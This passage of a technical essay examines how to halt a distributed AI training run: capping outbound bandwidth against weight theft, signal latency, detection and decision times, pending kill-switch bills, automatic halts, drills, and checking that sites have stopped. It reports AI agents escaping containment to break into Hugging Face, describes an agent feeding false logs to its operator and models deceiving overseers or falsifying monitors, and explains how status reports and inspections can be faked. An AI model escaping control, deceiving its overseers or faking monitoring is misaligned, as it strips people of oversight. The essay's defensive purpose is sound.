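The last column of the next table shows how much less of the model would escape if the stop command arrived 12 milliseconds sooner. Moving the trigger from the end of a line of sites to the middle saves about that much time.

| Total outgoing capacity | Time to copy the weights | Share copied in 30 minutes | Share saved by a signal 12 ms faster |
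|---|---|---|---|
| 6 petabits per second | 0.2 s | All | 6% |
| 2.3 terabits per second (23 × 100 gigabits) | 8 min | All | 0.002% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 3.2 hours | 16% | 0.0001% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 32 hours | 1.6% | 0.00001% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 13 days | 0.16% | 0.000001% |

Faster signalling saves practically no time on any ordinary outside connection. Using hollow-core fibre throughout the run would gain less than 8 milliseconds, whereas reducing the total capacity from 100 to 10 gigabits per second gives the operator almost 29 more hours to notice the theft and stop it.

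A designer can turn the formula round to find how much capacity to allow:

**largest acceptable capacity = acceptable share × size of the weights / time from the start of copying to the halt**

The longer a theft can go unnoticed, the lower the bandwidth limit must be. If the operator can halt the run within 30 minutes of the start of a theft and will accept the loss of 1% of the weights, the limit for all the sites together is 6.4 gigabits per second, or about 280 megabits per second each. If a theft could go unnoticed for a day, the limit for the whole run falls to about 130 megabits per second, which is less than many homes have.

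One percent may be stricter than necessary, because a thief who has half of a model's layers can't run it. But a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Models often work nearly as well with 4 bits per parameter as with 16, and at that size every copying time in the table falls to a quarter, so the 8 minutes become 2.

The limit on outbound traffic works best when the hardware imposes it. A network port built for 1 gigabit per second can't send faster, even if an intruder controls the software behind it. Training can proceed under this limit because most of the outside traffic is incoming training data. Little besides logs and status reports has to leave during training, as long as the developer keeps the checkpoints at the sites. The finished model has to leave eventually, but the developer could send it in 32 hours at 10 gigabits per second or carry it out on drives.

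Limiting the connection's capacity is much less effective against a model that acts over the connection instead of copying itself. Even at 1 gigabit per second, a site can send 225 gigabytes in half an hour, and an attack on another computer may need only a few kilobytes. To prevent such an attack, the operator has to restrict which outside computers the site can contact, or detect the attack early.

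### Sandberg's argument for fast local control

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) makes the best case for worrying about signal time. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that computers will keep getting faster while the signals that control them can't, because those signals already travel close to the speed of light. Today's processors switch about 100,000 times more slowly than the physics of ordinary matter permits. He also fits growth curves to the history of computing power per dollar, and even the pessimistic end of his range allows a further 100,000-fold improvement.

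A processor therefore gets more and more done while it waits for an answer from far away. If L is the distance, v the signal speed and f the number of processor cycles per second, then:

**cycles during a round trip = 2 × L × f / v**

(In Sandberg's paper, f is in the denominator, but then a faster processor would complete fewer cycles.) For a trigger in the middle of a 4,800 km line, L is 2,400 km and the round trip takes 24 milliseconds. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes 48 million cycles in that time, and a chip ten times as fast would complete 480 million. No improvement in the network could reduce either count by more than about a third.

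Sandberg thinks control tends to fail suddenly as delays grow. Someone who steers a boat with a slight delay can still hold a course, but with a longer delay each correction comes too late and the boat swings from side to side. He suggests putting fast control close to whatever needs controlling. He compares this to an empire where a rebellious province can raise an army before troops arrive from the distant capital. The empire survives by giving local governors the power to respond.

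Some machines already work this way. A car's airbag controller decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. If the controller were at the other end of the example run's fibre, the round trip for the report and the command would take 48 milliseconds, and the airbag would open too late. In Japan, seismic sensors stop trains before an earthquake's waves reach them. This works over a distance only because the warning travels much faster than the waves.

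The argument is sound for a single site but weaker for a synchronous run, because the speed of light limits the run as well as the operator. Chips a hundred times as fast would cut the computing in each step from 4.8 seconds to about 48 milliseconds. The gradients would still need 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, so updates could never come closer together than that. Only one or two more updates can finish while a stop command travels over the same fibre, however fast the chips become.

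A site that trains alone, or a model that acts from one site, doesn't have to wait for the ring. In those cases the gap Sandberg describes does open up as chips improve. The right response is a local trigger, because long-distance links are already close to their limit and improving them would help little.

Sandberg also names a limit on response speed that applies at any distance. A controller can't sensibly act until it has enough information to be reasonably sure that something is wrong. With fast computers, he expects waiting for that information to take longer than the calculation. If so, a controller can decide sooner only by relying on less evidence.

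### How long people take to notice and decide

Evidence from real incidents supports the second half of Sandberg's paper. In Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, sending out the correction took at most a minute, while finding the cause and choosing a response took more than 20 minutes.

AI incidents can take much longer to notice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios. OpenAI's rules require staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the agents would have stopped almost a day before they did any damage to Hugging Face.

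This is a company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different. But if it is even roughly right, better monitoring would have saved a day, which is 3.6 million times as long as a signal takes to travel the length of the example run's fibre.

Other evidence suggests that even a day may be optimistic. Anthropic's monitor missed half of the simulated attacks in the company's own test. Axios also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues describe an imaginary but plausible case in which an AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks. The firm that runs the agent notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs. Shortening the other delays doesn't help if nobody detects the danger.

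If detection takes a day, the decision 30 minutes, the signal 12 milliseconds and stopping the machines 3 seconds, halving the detection time would save 12 hours. Halving the decision time would save 15 minutes, the signal time 6 milliseconds, and the local stop time 1.5 seconds.

Detection is a research problem, but an operator can decide faster with ordinary preparation. Sandberg draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divides possible jumps in AI ability into slow, medium and fast ones. In a slow jump, society has time to think, and in a fast one, human decisions come too late to matter. In a medium jump, people have no time to deliberate carefully but can still carry out plans they made beforehand. A list of signs that justify a halt, agreed before the run starts, would be such a plan.

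*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the questions that someone has to answer before ordering a shutdown: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls the mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. For a deployed AI system with many customers, finding the answers might take days. The operator of a distributed training run can answer all but the first in advance, because one organisation coordinates the sites and knows where they are.

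Thirty minutes may still be the right amount of time for some decisions. Sandberg says a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about 5 minutes, which leaves very little time to find out whether a launch was an accident. An operator who limits outgoing capacity so that a theft takes several hours has time to consult others before acting.

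### How quickly a government could order a halt

This assumes that the operator is willing and able to stop the run. If not, a government would have to step in, which at present would probably be the slowest way to halt it.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They found legal uncertainties at nearly every point, including who has the authority to order network companies to disconnect a site. A court could order a data centre to shut down, but that takes time. Their conclusion covers a moderately dangerous system that needs stopping, not a catastrophe that threatens civilisation, in which officials might simply ignore the law.

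Their paper is about data centres that run finished models. It treats finding the sites as an obstacle, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise treats knowing where the hardware is as a precondition for shutting it down. This obstacle is smaller for training. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so it can happen at many small sites that are hard to find, but a 10-gigawatt training run would not be hard to find. The legal obstacles would be much the same, and the backup power at many sites would keep the chips running after a power cut.

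Several bills in the US Congress would give officials clearer powers. The closest to an emergency halt is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order shutdowns after a serious incident.

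Lieu's draft of 13 July sets no time limit for the halt itself. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The time limits in numbers are for paperwork:

- A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The example run would complete 270,000 steps in that time, or 15% of its training.
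- It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.
- The Secretary would have five days to answer, after which the request would count as refused.

The Secretary could presumably write a deadline into an order. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days of the law's passage, and these would be a natural place to set a maximum halt time. The duty to preserve the weights also affects the choice of method, because a company that cut power at the breakers first might have only its last checkpoint to hand over.

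The bill would probably not apply to the example run. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a new model still in training has earned nothing. The bill requires abilities that include stopping inference (running a trained model), but it doesn't mention training runs. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

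Even if the bill did apply, a company might find it cheaper to disobey. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, while the example run does $178 million worth of computing a day. The government could also sue, which might worry the company more.

The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more relevant to training. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could cover a training run and could come before any harm had happened.

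Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the bill without the usual procedure, a step that requires every senator's consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such a broad rule might force doctors to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions. Anews mentions no time limit for a shutdown under the bill.

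None of the three bills had become law by the beginning of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the end of the year. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its term ends in early January, and must then be reintroduced. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which may help his bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take, and that the states may act sooner than Congress.

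Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for settling who should decide on a shutdown but not how to carry it out. This is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would at least require companies to keep a means of shutting down. Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, makes the more specific complaint about kill-switch legislation that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm. Marlin also calls detection "the real bottleneck", and a shutdown order would not improve detection.

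### Automatic halts and false alarms

A program that halts the run without asking anyone removes the decision time almost completely. Whether that is worth it depends on how often the program is wrong, and on how much harm would happen while people made up their minds. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the harm that a genuine emergency would do during the time people need to decide, and F the cost of a false halt. An automatic halt is worth having if:

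**p × H > (1 − p) × F**

The cheapest automatic halt pauses the chips and keeps the weights in memory while staff check the alarm. If the check takes 30 minutes, a false alarm costs the example run $3.7 million in idle chips.

If a genuine emergency would do $100 million of damage in those 30 minutes, the automatic pause pays for itself as long as at least one alarm in 28 is genuine. (The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure in one of its definitions of a serious incident.) If a thief would get away with the whole model, one genuine alarm in 4,800 is enough. This takes the $17.8 billion cost of the run's computing over 100 days as a rough measure of what the weights are worth.

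These standards are hard to meet. A hypothetical monitor that checks the run once per step and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 would produce 18 false alarms over 1.8 million steps, and pausing for each of them would cost $67 million in total. If the chance of a real attack during the run is 1% and the monitor catches half of all attacks, about one alarm in 3,600 is genuine. That rate is just high enough to justify an automatic pause against theft. For the emergency with $100 million of damage, it is too low by a factor of more than 100, so the operator should let a person decide whether to pause.

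The harm from waiting and the disruption from a false alarm can both change. If the outside connections are so slow that copying the weights takes 32 hours, hardly any harm happens in the first 30 minutes, so there is no need to pause the run before a person has looked at the alarm. A narrower response also makes false alarms less disruptive. A program could close the outside connections at the slightest suspicion with almost no disruption, because the sites can go on training without them. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader shutdowns generally disrupt more. Salesforce already sells Agent Kill Switch, which can stop a single request, one AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. A training run could use something similar to stop one suspicious rollout and leave the other chips running.

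Training runs are better suited to automatic halts than most AI systems, since nobody outside the company depends on them from minute to minute. A false alarm that shut down a model used by hospitals could harm patients, but one that halts a training run mainly costs the developer money, provided that the chips lower their power use gradually to protect the grid.

The hard part is choosing what should set off the halt. Sandberg discusses stock exchange circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. They need a measurement that changes whenever there is real trouble and at no other time. A measurement that also changes at harmless moments causes false alarms, and one that stays the same during some kinds of trouble makes people feel safer than they are. Automatic shutdown has long been routine in refineries and chemical plants, where sensors can measure hazardous conditions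 such as excessive pressure, but nobody has a gauge for whether a model is deceiving its developers.

Programs that react quickly can also react to false alarms. In 2013, the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped, apparently because traders or their programs mistook the tweet for current news. Sandberg explains that checking such a signal takes longer than acting on it, so the fastest participants don't check.

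Leaving the decision to people also has a weakness when the danger is the model itself. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise shut it down. It could also falsify the monitoring at the same time, they add, so it might deliberately make several safeguards fail together. An automatic halt takes the decision away from people but still depends on the monitoring. OpenAI's rule seems a sensible compromise, because to keep running, a model would have to convince staff that the alarm is false, and confusing them would not be enough. But staff who have seen 17 false alarms may be easy to convince, so the number of false alarms matters even when a person makes the decision.

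### When milliseconds matter

Faster long-distance signalling is worth paying for only if the harm happens within a fraction of a second, a program detects it and decides to act, and the site can carry out the command just as quickly. The evidence of harm must also come from outside the site, because otherwise a local trigger would be faster than any remote one.

A faster signal matters when the command closes a network link, but hardly at all when it stops machines, because stopping them takes much longer than sending the signal. Breakers take about 100 milliseconds to cut the power, so a 12-millisecond signal is only about a tenth of the time from decision to halt. Killing the processes takes seconds, so the signal's share is well below 1%. Closing a network link might take only 1 millisecond, in which case the signal accounts for more than 90% of the delay.

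Milliseconds of signal time matter for links only if the capacity is enormous. Suppose a theft of the weights can be detected only by comparing the sites, so local triggers miss it. If each site has a 100-gigabit outside connection, about 0.005% of the weights would get out during 24 milliseconds of signal time. If there is a 6-petabit link to a building that the halt doesn't cover, an eighth of them would. Removing that link or extending the halt to the building would be cheaper and safer than paying for a faster signal.

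## Testing the halt and checking that every site has stopped

An operator can estimate a halt time from cable lengths and default settings, but only a test will reveal a forgotten setting or a stuck breaker. A useful test covers all the sites, includes some failures, and relies on evidence that a faulty or hostile site can't easily fake.

### A test procedure

1. Write down the kind of halt, the method and the time limit. For instance, the chips at all 23 sites of the example run must stop computing within 30 seconds of the decision, while the servers stay on.
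2. Synchronise the clocks at the trigger and the sites, and compare them again after the drill. If a site's clock is 5 milliseconds behind, a command that took 12 milliseconds will seem to have taken 7. Local stop time needs only the site's own clock.
3. Trigger the halt at a random moment, without warning the staff at the sites. The grid operator does need to know roughly when to expect a drill, because several gigawatts of demand may disappear.
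4. Record when the command arrived at each site, when the last chip stopped, and what made it stop. Keep the records on equipment that the training software can't alter.
5. In some drills, leave the run halted for an hour to see whether a scheduler restarts it.
6. Repeat the drill with the links to each site cut in turn. Unplugging a cable tests only the easy case, so also discard packets silently while the link appears to work.
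7. Repeat it with the main control centre disabled. Staff elsewhere then have to send the command without that centre's computers, keys or people.
8. Report the slowest site in the slowest drill under each condition, and count any site that didn't stop as a failure.

A drill that begins with the halt command leaves out detecting the danger and deciding to halt, which usually take the longest. To include these steps, the organiser can plant a harmless sign of danger, such as a program that sends dummy data out of a site the way a thief would send the model's weights.

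The slowest result matters because an average can hide a failed halt. If 22 sites stop after 3 seconds and one takes 10 minutes, the average is 29 seconds, which is within the 30-second limit. If the slow site never reports and the operator leaves it out, the average falls to 3 seconds and the drill appears to have passed easily.

### What a few successful drills can show

A mechanism that has worked in every drill may still fail fairly often. If each halt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

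**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is too high for very small n.

| Successful drills, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ten perfect drills can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a mechanism that fails in up to 26% of halts. Counting each site separately doesn't lower that figure. Ten drills at 23 sites make 230 successful stops, which lowers the upper bound on a single site's failure rate to 1.3%. But if each of the 23 sites independently failed 1.3% of the time, at least one would fail in 26% of halts.

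The bound also assumes that the drills resemble the emergency. Ten drills on one afternoon all test the halt with the same software, staff and weather. After a major software update, earlier successful drills are weaker evidence that the halt will work.

Measured halt times also need an allowance, because the next halt may be slower than any drill. If conditions stay the same, the chance that it will be slower than all n drills before it is 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten drills. If the slowest of ten drills took 29 seconds, a 30-second limit leaves too little margin.

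### Evidence that a site has stopped

Every kind of evidence can be wrong in both directions.

| Evidence | Why a site may look stopped while its chips run | Why it may look active after its chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | The meter is on the grid supply and the chips are on batteries or generators | Cooling or dummy calculations still draw power |
| Network traffic | The site is training alone or using a link that nobody monitors | Servers still send logs and status messages |
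| Chip status reports | An intruder or the model falsifies them | The latest report is out of date |
| Inspection | The running machines are in a room the inspector doesn't see | Fans and lights stay on while the chips are idle |

A meter between the batteries and the racks avoids the problem with backup power, but one meter for a whole site isn't precise enough. An average site in the example run draws 435 megawatts, so a 1% error is about 4.4 megawatts, enough to hide 22 running racks with nearly 1,600 GPUs. That is slightly more GPUs than NVIDIA used at either site of its 1,000 km run. A meter on each rack would show which racks were still running.

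In a synchronous run, network silence is good evidence that a site has stopped training. But with the original form of DiLoCo, a site in the example run could send no network traffic for 42 minutes and still be training.

Chip status reports are the most detailed evidence and the easiest to fake, because they normally pass through software on the host computer. The operator can prevent the reuse of old reports by putting a new random number in each request, as with permission renewals, and having the chip sign it together with its reply. The signature identifies the chip that replied, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate reading unless the circuit that measures the chip's activity is also protected. A sensible check requires both a low reading on the rack's meter and a signed report, so that someone would have to falsify two separate systems. After a power cut, the operator has to rely on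 meters and breaker sensors with their own power supply.

Inspectors can find things that no remote reading shows, but they may need hours to arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates inspection as highly effective for checking where exported chips are, though costly and intrusive. It also describes how people can fool inspectors. According to a 2026 US indictment, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the missing servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

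That deception was meant to make absent machines look present, but after a halt the greater danger is that running machines look absent or idle. An inspector therefore needs the site's electrical plan and must follow the cables to every room that still has power. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives and physically probing the equipment. Video tours are faster and cheaper, but a company can stage them or generate the pictures with AI.

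### Unanswered messages and the wait for confirmation

If the trigger sends a stop command to a site and gets no reply, the command may have been lost, leaving the site still computing. The site may also have stopped and its reply been lost, or it may have cut its own power before it could reply. An intruder may also be blocking the reply while the machines run. The operator can't distinguish these four cases from the trigger, so the record should list the site's status as "unknown". Repeating the command improves the chance of an answer, but the operator can treat silence as a stop only if the site's permission to run expires.

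Confirmation takes at least a round trip plus the local stop time. On the intact ring of the example run, the round trip takes up to 24 milliseconds. A round trip from the operator in San Francisco to New Jersey takes about 72 milliseconds, based on Microsoft's measurements. If the site there kills its processes in 3 seconds, the operator can expect confirmation after about 3.07 seconds. A reply after 0.1 seconds can only mean that the command has arrived. The site should send separate messages for "received" and "stopped" so that nobody confuses them.

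Even a genuine confirmation shows only that the site had stopped when it replied. The site may have restarted since, so the operator has to keep asking.

### Checking a site's location by delay

A confirmation is of little use if it comes from the wrong machines. A developer could falsely claim that chips are at a site covered by the halt, and an operator might then send inspectors to the wrong building or cut its power.

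The speed of light provides a check. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends a random number to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, so:

**largest possible distance = c × round-trip time / 2**

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the responder is within about 1,500 km (299,792 km/s × 0.005 s), whatever medium carried the signal. If the signal travelled only through ordinary fibre, the responder is within about 1,020 km. But the verifier usually can't rule out a microwave link or hollow-core fibre on part of the route, so it can't treat the 1,020 km limit as proven.

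Timing a chip's reply can expose a false claim about its location. If a chip said to be near Rockford, Illinois, answers a landmark server in Sayreville, New Jersey, within 5 milliseconds, the responder must be within 750 km of Sayreville. It can't be near Rockford, which is 1,250 km away.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because the chip may be far away, the route may be indirect or congested, or the owner may have added a delay on purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that a verifier can use past measurements to estimate the most likely locations. This helps when owners are honest, but a dishonest owner can still make a nearby chip look distant.

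Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used reply times to check the locations of rented GPUs. With 168 usable measuring devices around the world, they located an NVIDIA B200 to within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tested. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. They discarded results from another device that reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its own registered location was wrong. They located an older V100, which was farther from the nearest device, to within 270 km of its declared site.

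The method did much worse with fewer landmarks. In a run on a machine in Bulgaria, only 30 of 48 landmarks gave a measurement, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

These results assume that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, roughly their speed in ordinary fibre. Strict proof requires using the full speed of light, which makes the radius of every circle 50% larger. The 0.79-millisecond reply then places the B200 within 118 km of the nearest device, rather than within 79 km.

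A relay is harder to guard against. The owner could put an ordinary server at the claimed site to answer the landmarks while the GPUs run elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose to prevent this by also recording tiny differences in memory speed across the chip, which form a fingerprint that another chip can't reproduce. This seems to solve only part of the problem. A full sweep of the B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, so a nearby server could answer the timed messages at once and fetch the fingerprint from a distant chip afterwards. The fast reply has to come from the chip, signed with a key that the owner can't extract. A relay would then have to wait for the distant chip, and the delay would reveal it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a similar point about protecting the key.

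Experts differ on how useful the method is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls its precision relatively low, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects it to identify only the country in most cases, though a landmark close to the chip could do far better. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and think exporters could introduce it within about a year, following up suspicious results with a video check or a visit. The disagreement is largely about landmarks. A developer who wants to prove where 23 known sites are can put a landmark beside each one, and a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would then prove that the chip is within 15 km of the landmark.

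A check that relies on replies from the chips has to happen before the halt, because a chip without power can't reply. The check also can't detect chips that the developer never declared.

### How nuclear plants test emergency shutdown

Nuclear engineers have timed emergency stops for decades. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Cutting the current lets the rods fall into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. A loss of power therefore stops the reactor, much as a site with an expiring permission stops when it loses contact.

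The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors give 2.2 seconds as a typical limit for a control rod to fall nearly to the bottom, counted from when the voltage of the magnet holding it begins to drop. Some plants have a limit of 2.7 seconds. Measured times are usually about 1.5 seconds. After removing a reactor's lid, as they do at each refuelling, operators have to time every rod before restarting, and each rod has to meet the limit regardless of the average.

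The time a control rod takes to fall corresponds to a site's local stop time. Nuclear plants separately test the sensors and relays that act before the rod falls. Their safety calculations also assume that the most effective rod doesn't fall, so the other rods must be able to shut down the reactor without it. A full halt of a training run has no such margin, because every site has to stop.

Routine tests can miss faults, as two incidents at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey showed in February 1983. In the first, the automatic shutdown system failed, but nobody noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. Three days later, both breakers that should have automatically cut the current failed to open, and operators stopped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. A halt drill can hide a fault in the same way. If a site's permission expires just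 as a command fails, the site still stops and the drill looks successful. The training run's operator should therefore record what stopped each site and test the command and the expiry timer separately.

At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in June 1980, 76 of 185 control rods failed to go in fully, and the operators needed several more attempts over about 15 minutes to get them in. In this type of reactor, water pressure drives the rods in, and the water they displace drains into a shared volume, part of which was already full. Testing one rod at a time would probably not have revealed the fault, because a single rod displaces little water.

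Testing one site of a training run leaves similar gaps. The test doesn't show whether one server can deliver the command to all 23 sites, whether the other sites carry on without the one that stopped, or how the grid reacts when they all stop. It also doesn't cover sites with a different arrangement of batteries and breakers. Even if the sites were identical and failed independently, 100 tests without a failure at one of them would only put an upper bound on the chance of failure of 3% for each site and about 50% for a halt of all 23. Lowering the bound for all 23 to 1% would take about 6,900 tests.

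An operator can test the power cut at all sites together before training begins, by opening all the breakers while the machines draw little power. During the run, the operator can halt training at all sites while dummy calculations keep up the demand for power, and can test a real power cut at one site at a time. Cutting the power to all the sites at full load would be reckless because of the shock to the grid.

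### What drills cost, and proposals to require them

Idle chips cost the example run about $7.4 million an hour, so a five-minute pause that keeps the weights in memory costs about $620,000. Thirty such drills would cost $18.5 million, or 0.1% of the run's computing. The 300 drills needed to lower the bound to 1% would cost $185 million and take 25 hours, slightly more than 1% of the run. Drills that erase working memory cost more because the developer also has to reload a checkpoint and repeat the lost training. Scheduling these drills just after a checkpoint avoids most of the repeated work but makes them easier to predict.

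The trigger can test delivery alone, with almost no disruption to the run, by sending a message that each site's controller acknowledges without stopping anything. If the sites run on an expiring permission, every renewal already tests the link but not the breakers.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares this to the Moscow–Washington hotline, on which the two sides exchange test messages every hour. The shutdowns would total only 10 minutes a year, and a company that had never built a working switch would have to build one. But two drills a year are too few to measure reliability, since 30 drills would take 15 years. A 100-day training run would also have only about a 55% chance of including one. Developers would need to hold drills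 in every large run, with far more frequent test messages in between.

Drills are harder to justify for services that people rely on. The Indian Express (2026) reports the objection that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are interconnected. Drills on a training run mostly avoid this problem, as long as the grid can handle the sudden halt.

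California has gone further than ControlAI's proposal on who should check the results. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches about two years earlier, signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several possible changes to the law, including a required "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organisation would check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. The order doesn't itself require any company to build or test a switch, set a maximum halt time, or specify whether the switch would have to stop training as well as models in use.

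The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training as well as deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state could use its power when a company refused to act. These measures need new legislation, which California's lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation.

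A certificate that a kill switch works would mean little without the test conditions. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a hardware-level shutdown can disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. For a distributed run, the certificate should list the kind of halt, the sites, the failures the auditor simulated and the slowest time to halt.

The auditor also has to be free to report a bad result. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. In a halt test, the auditor should choose when the drill happens and collect the readings directly from the meters, because a company that controls the timing and the readings can prepare for the test or leave out the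 site that failed.
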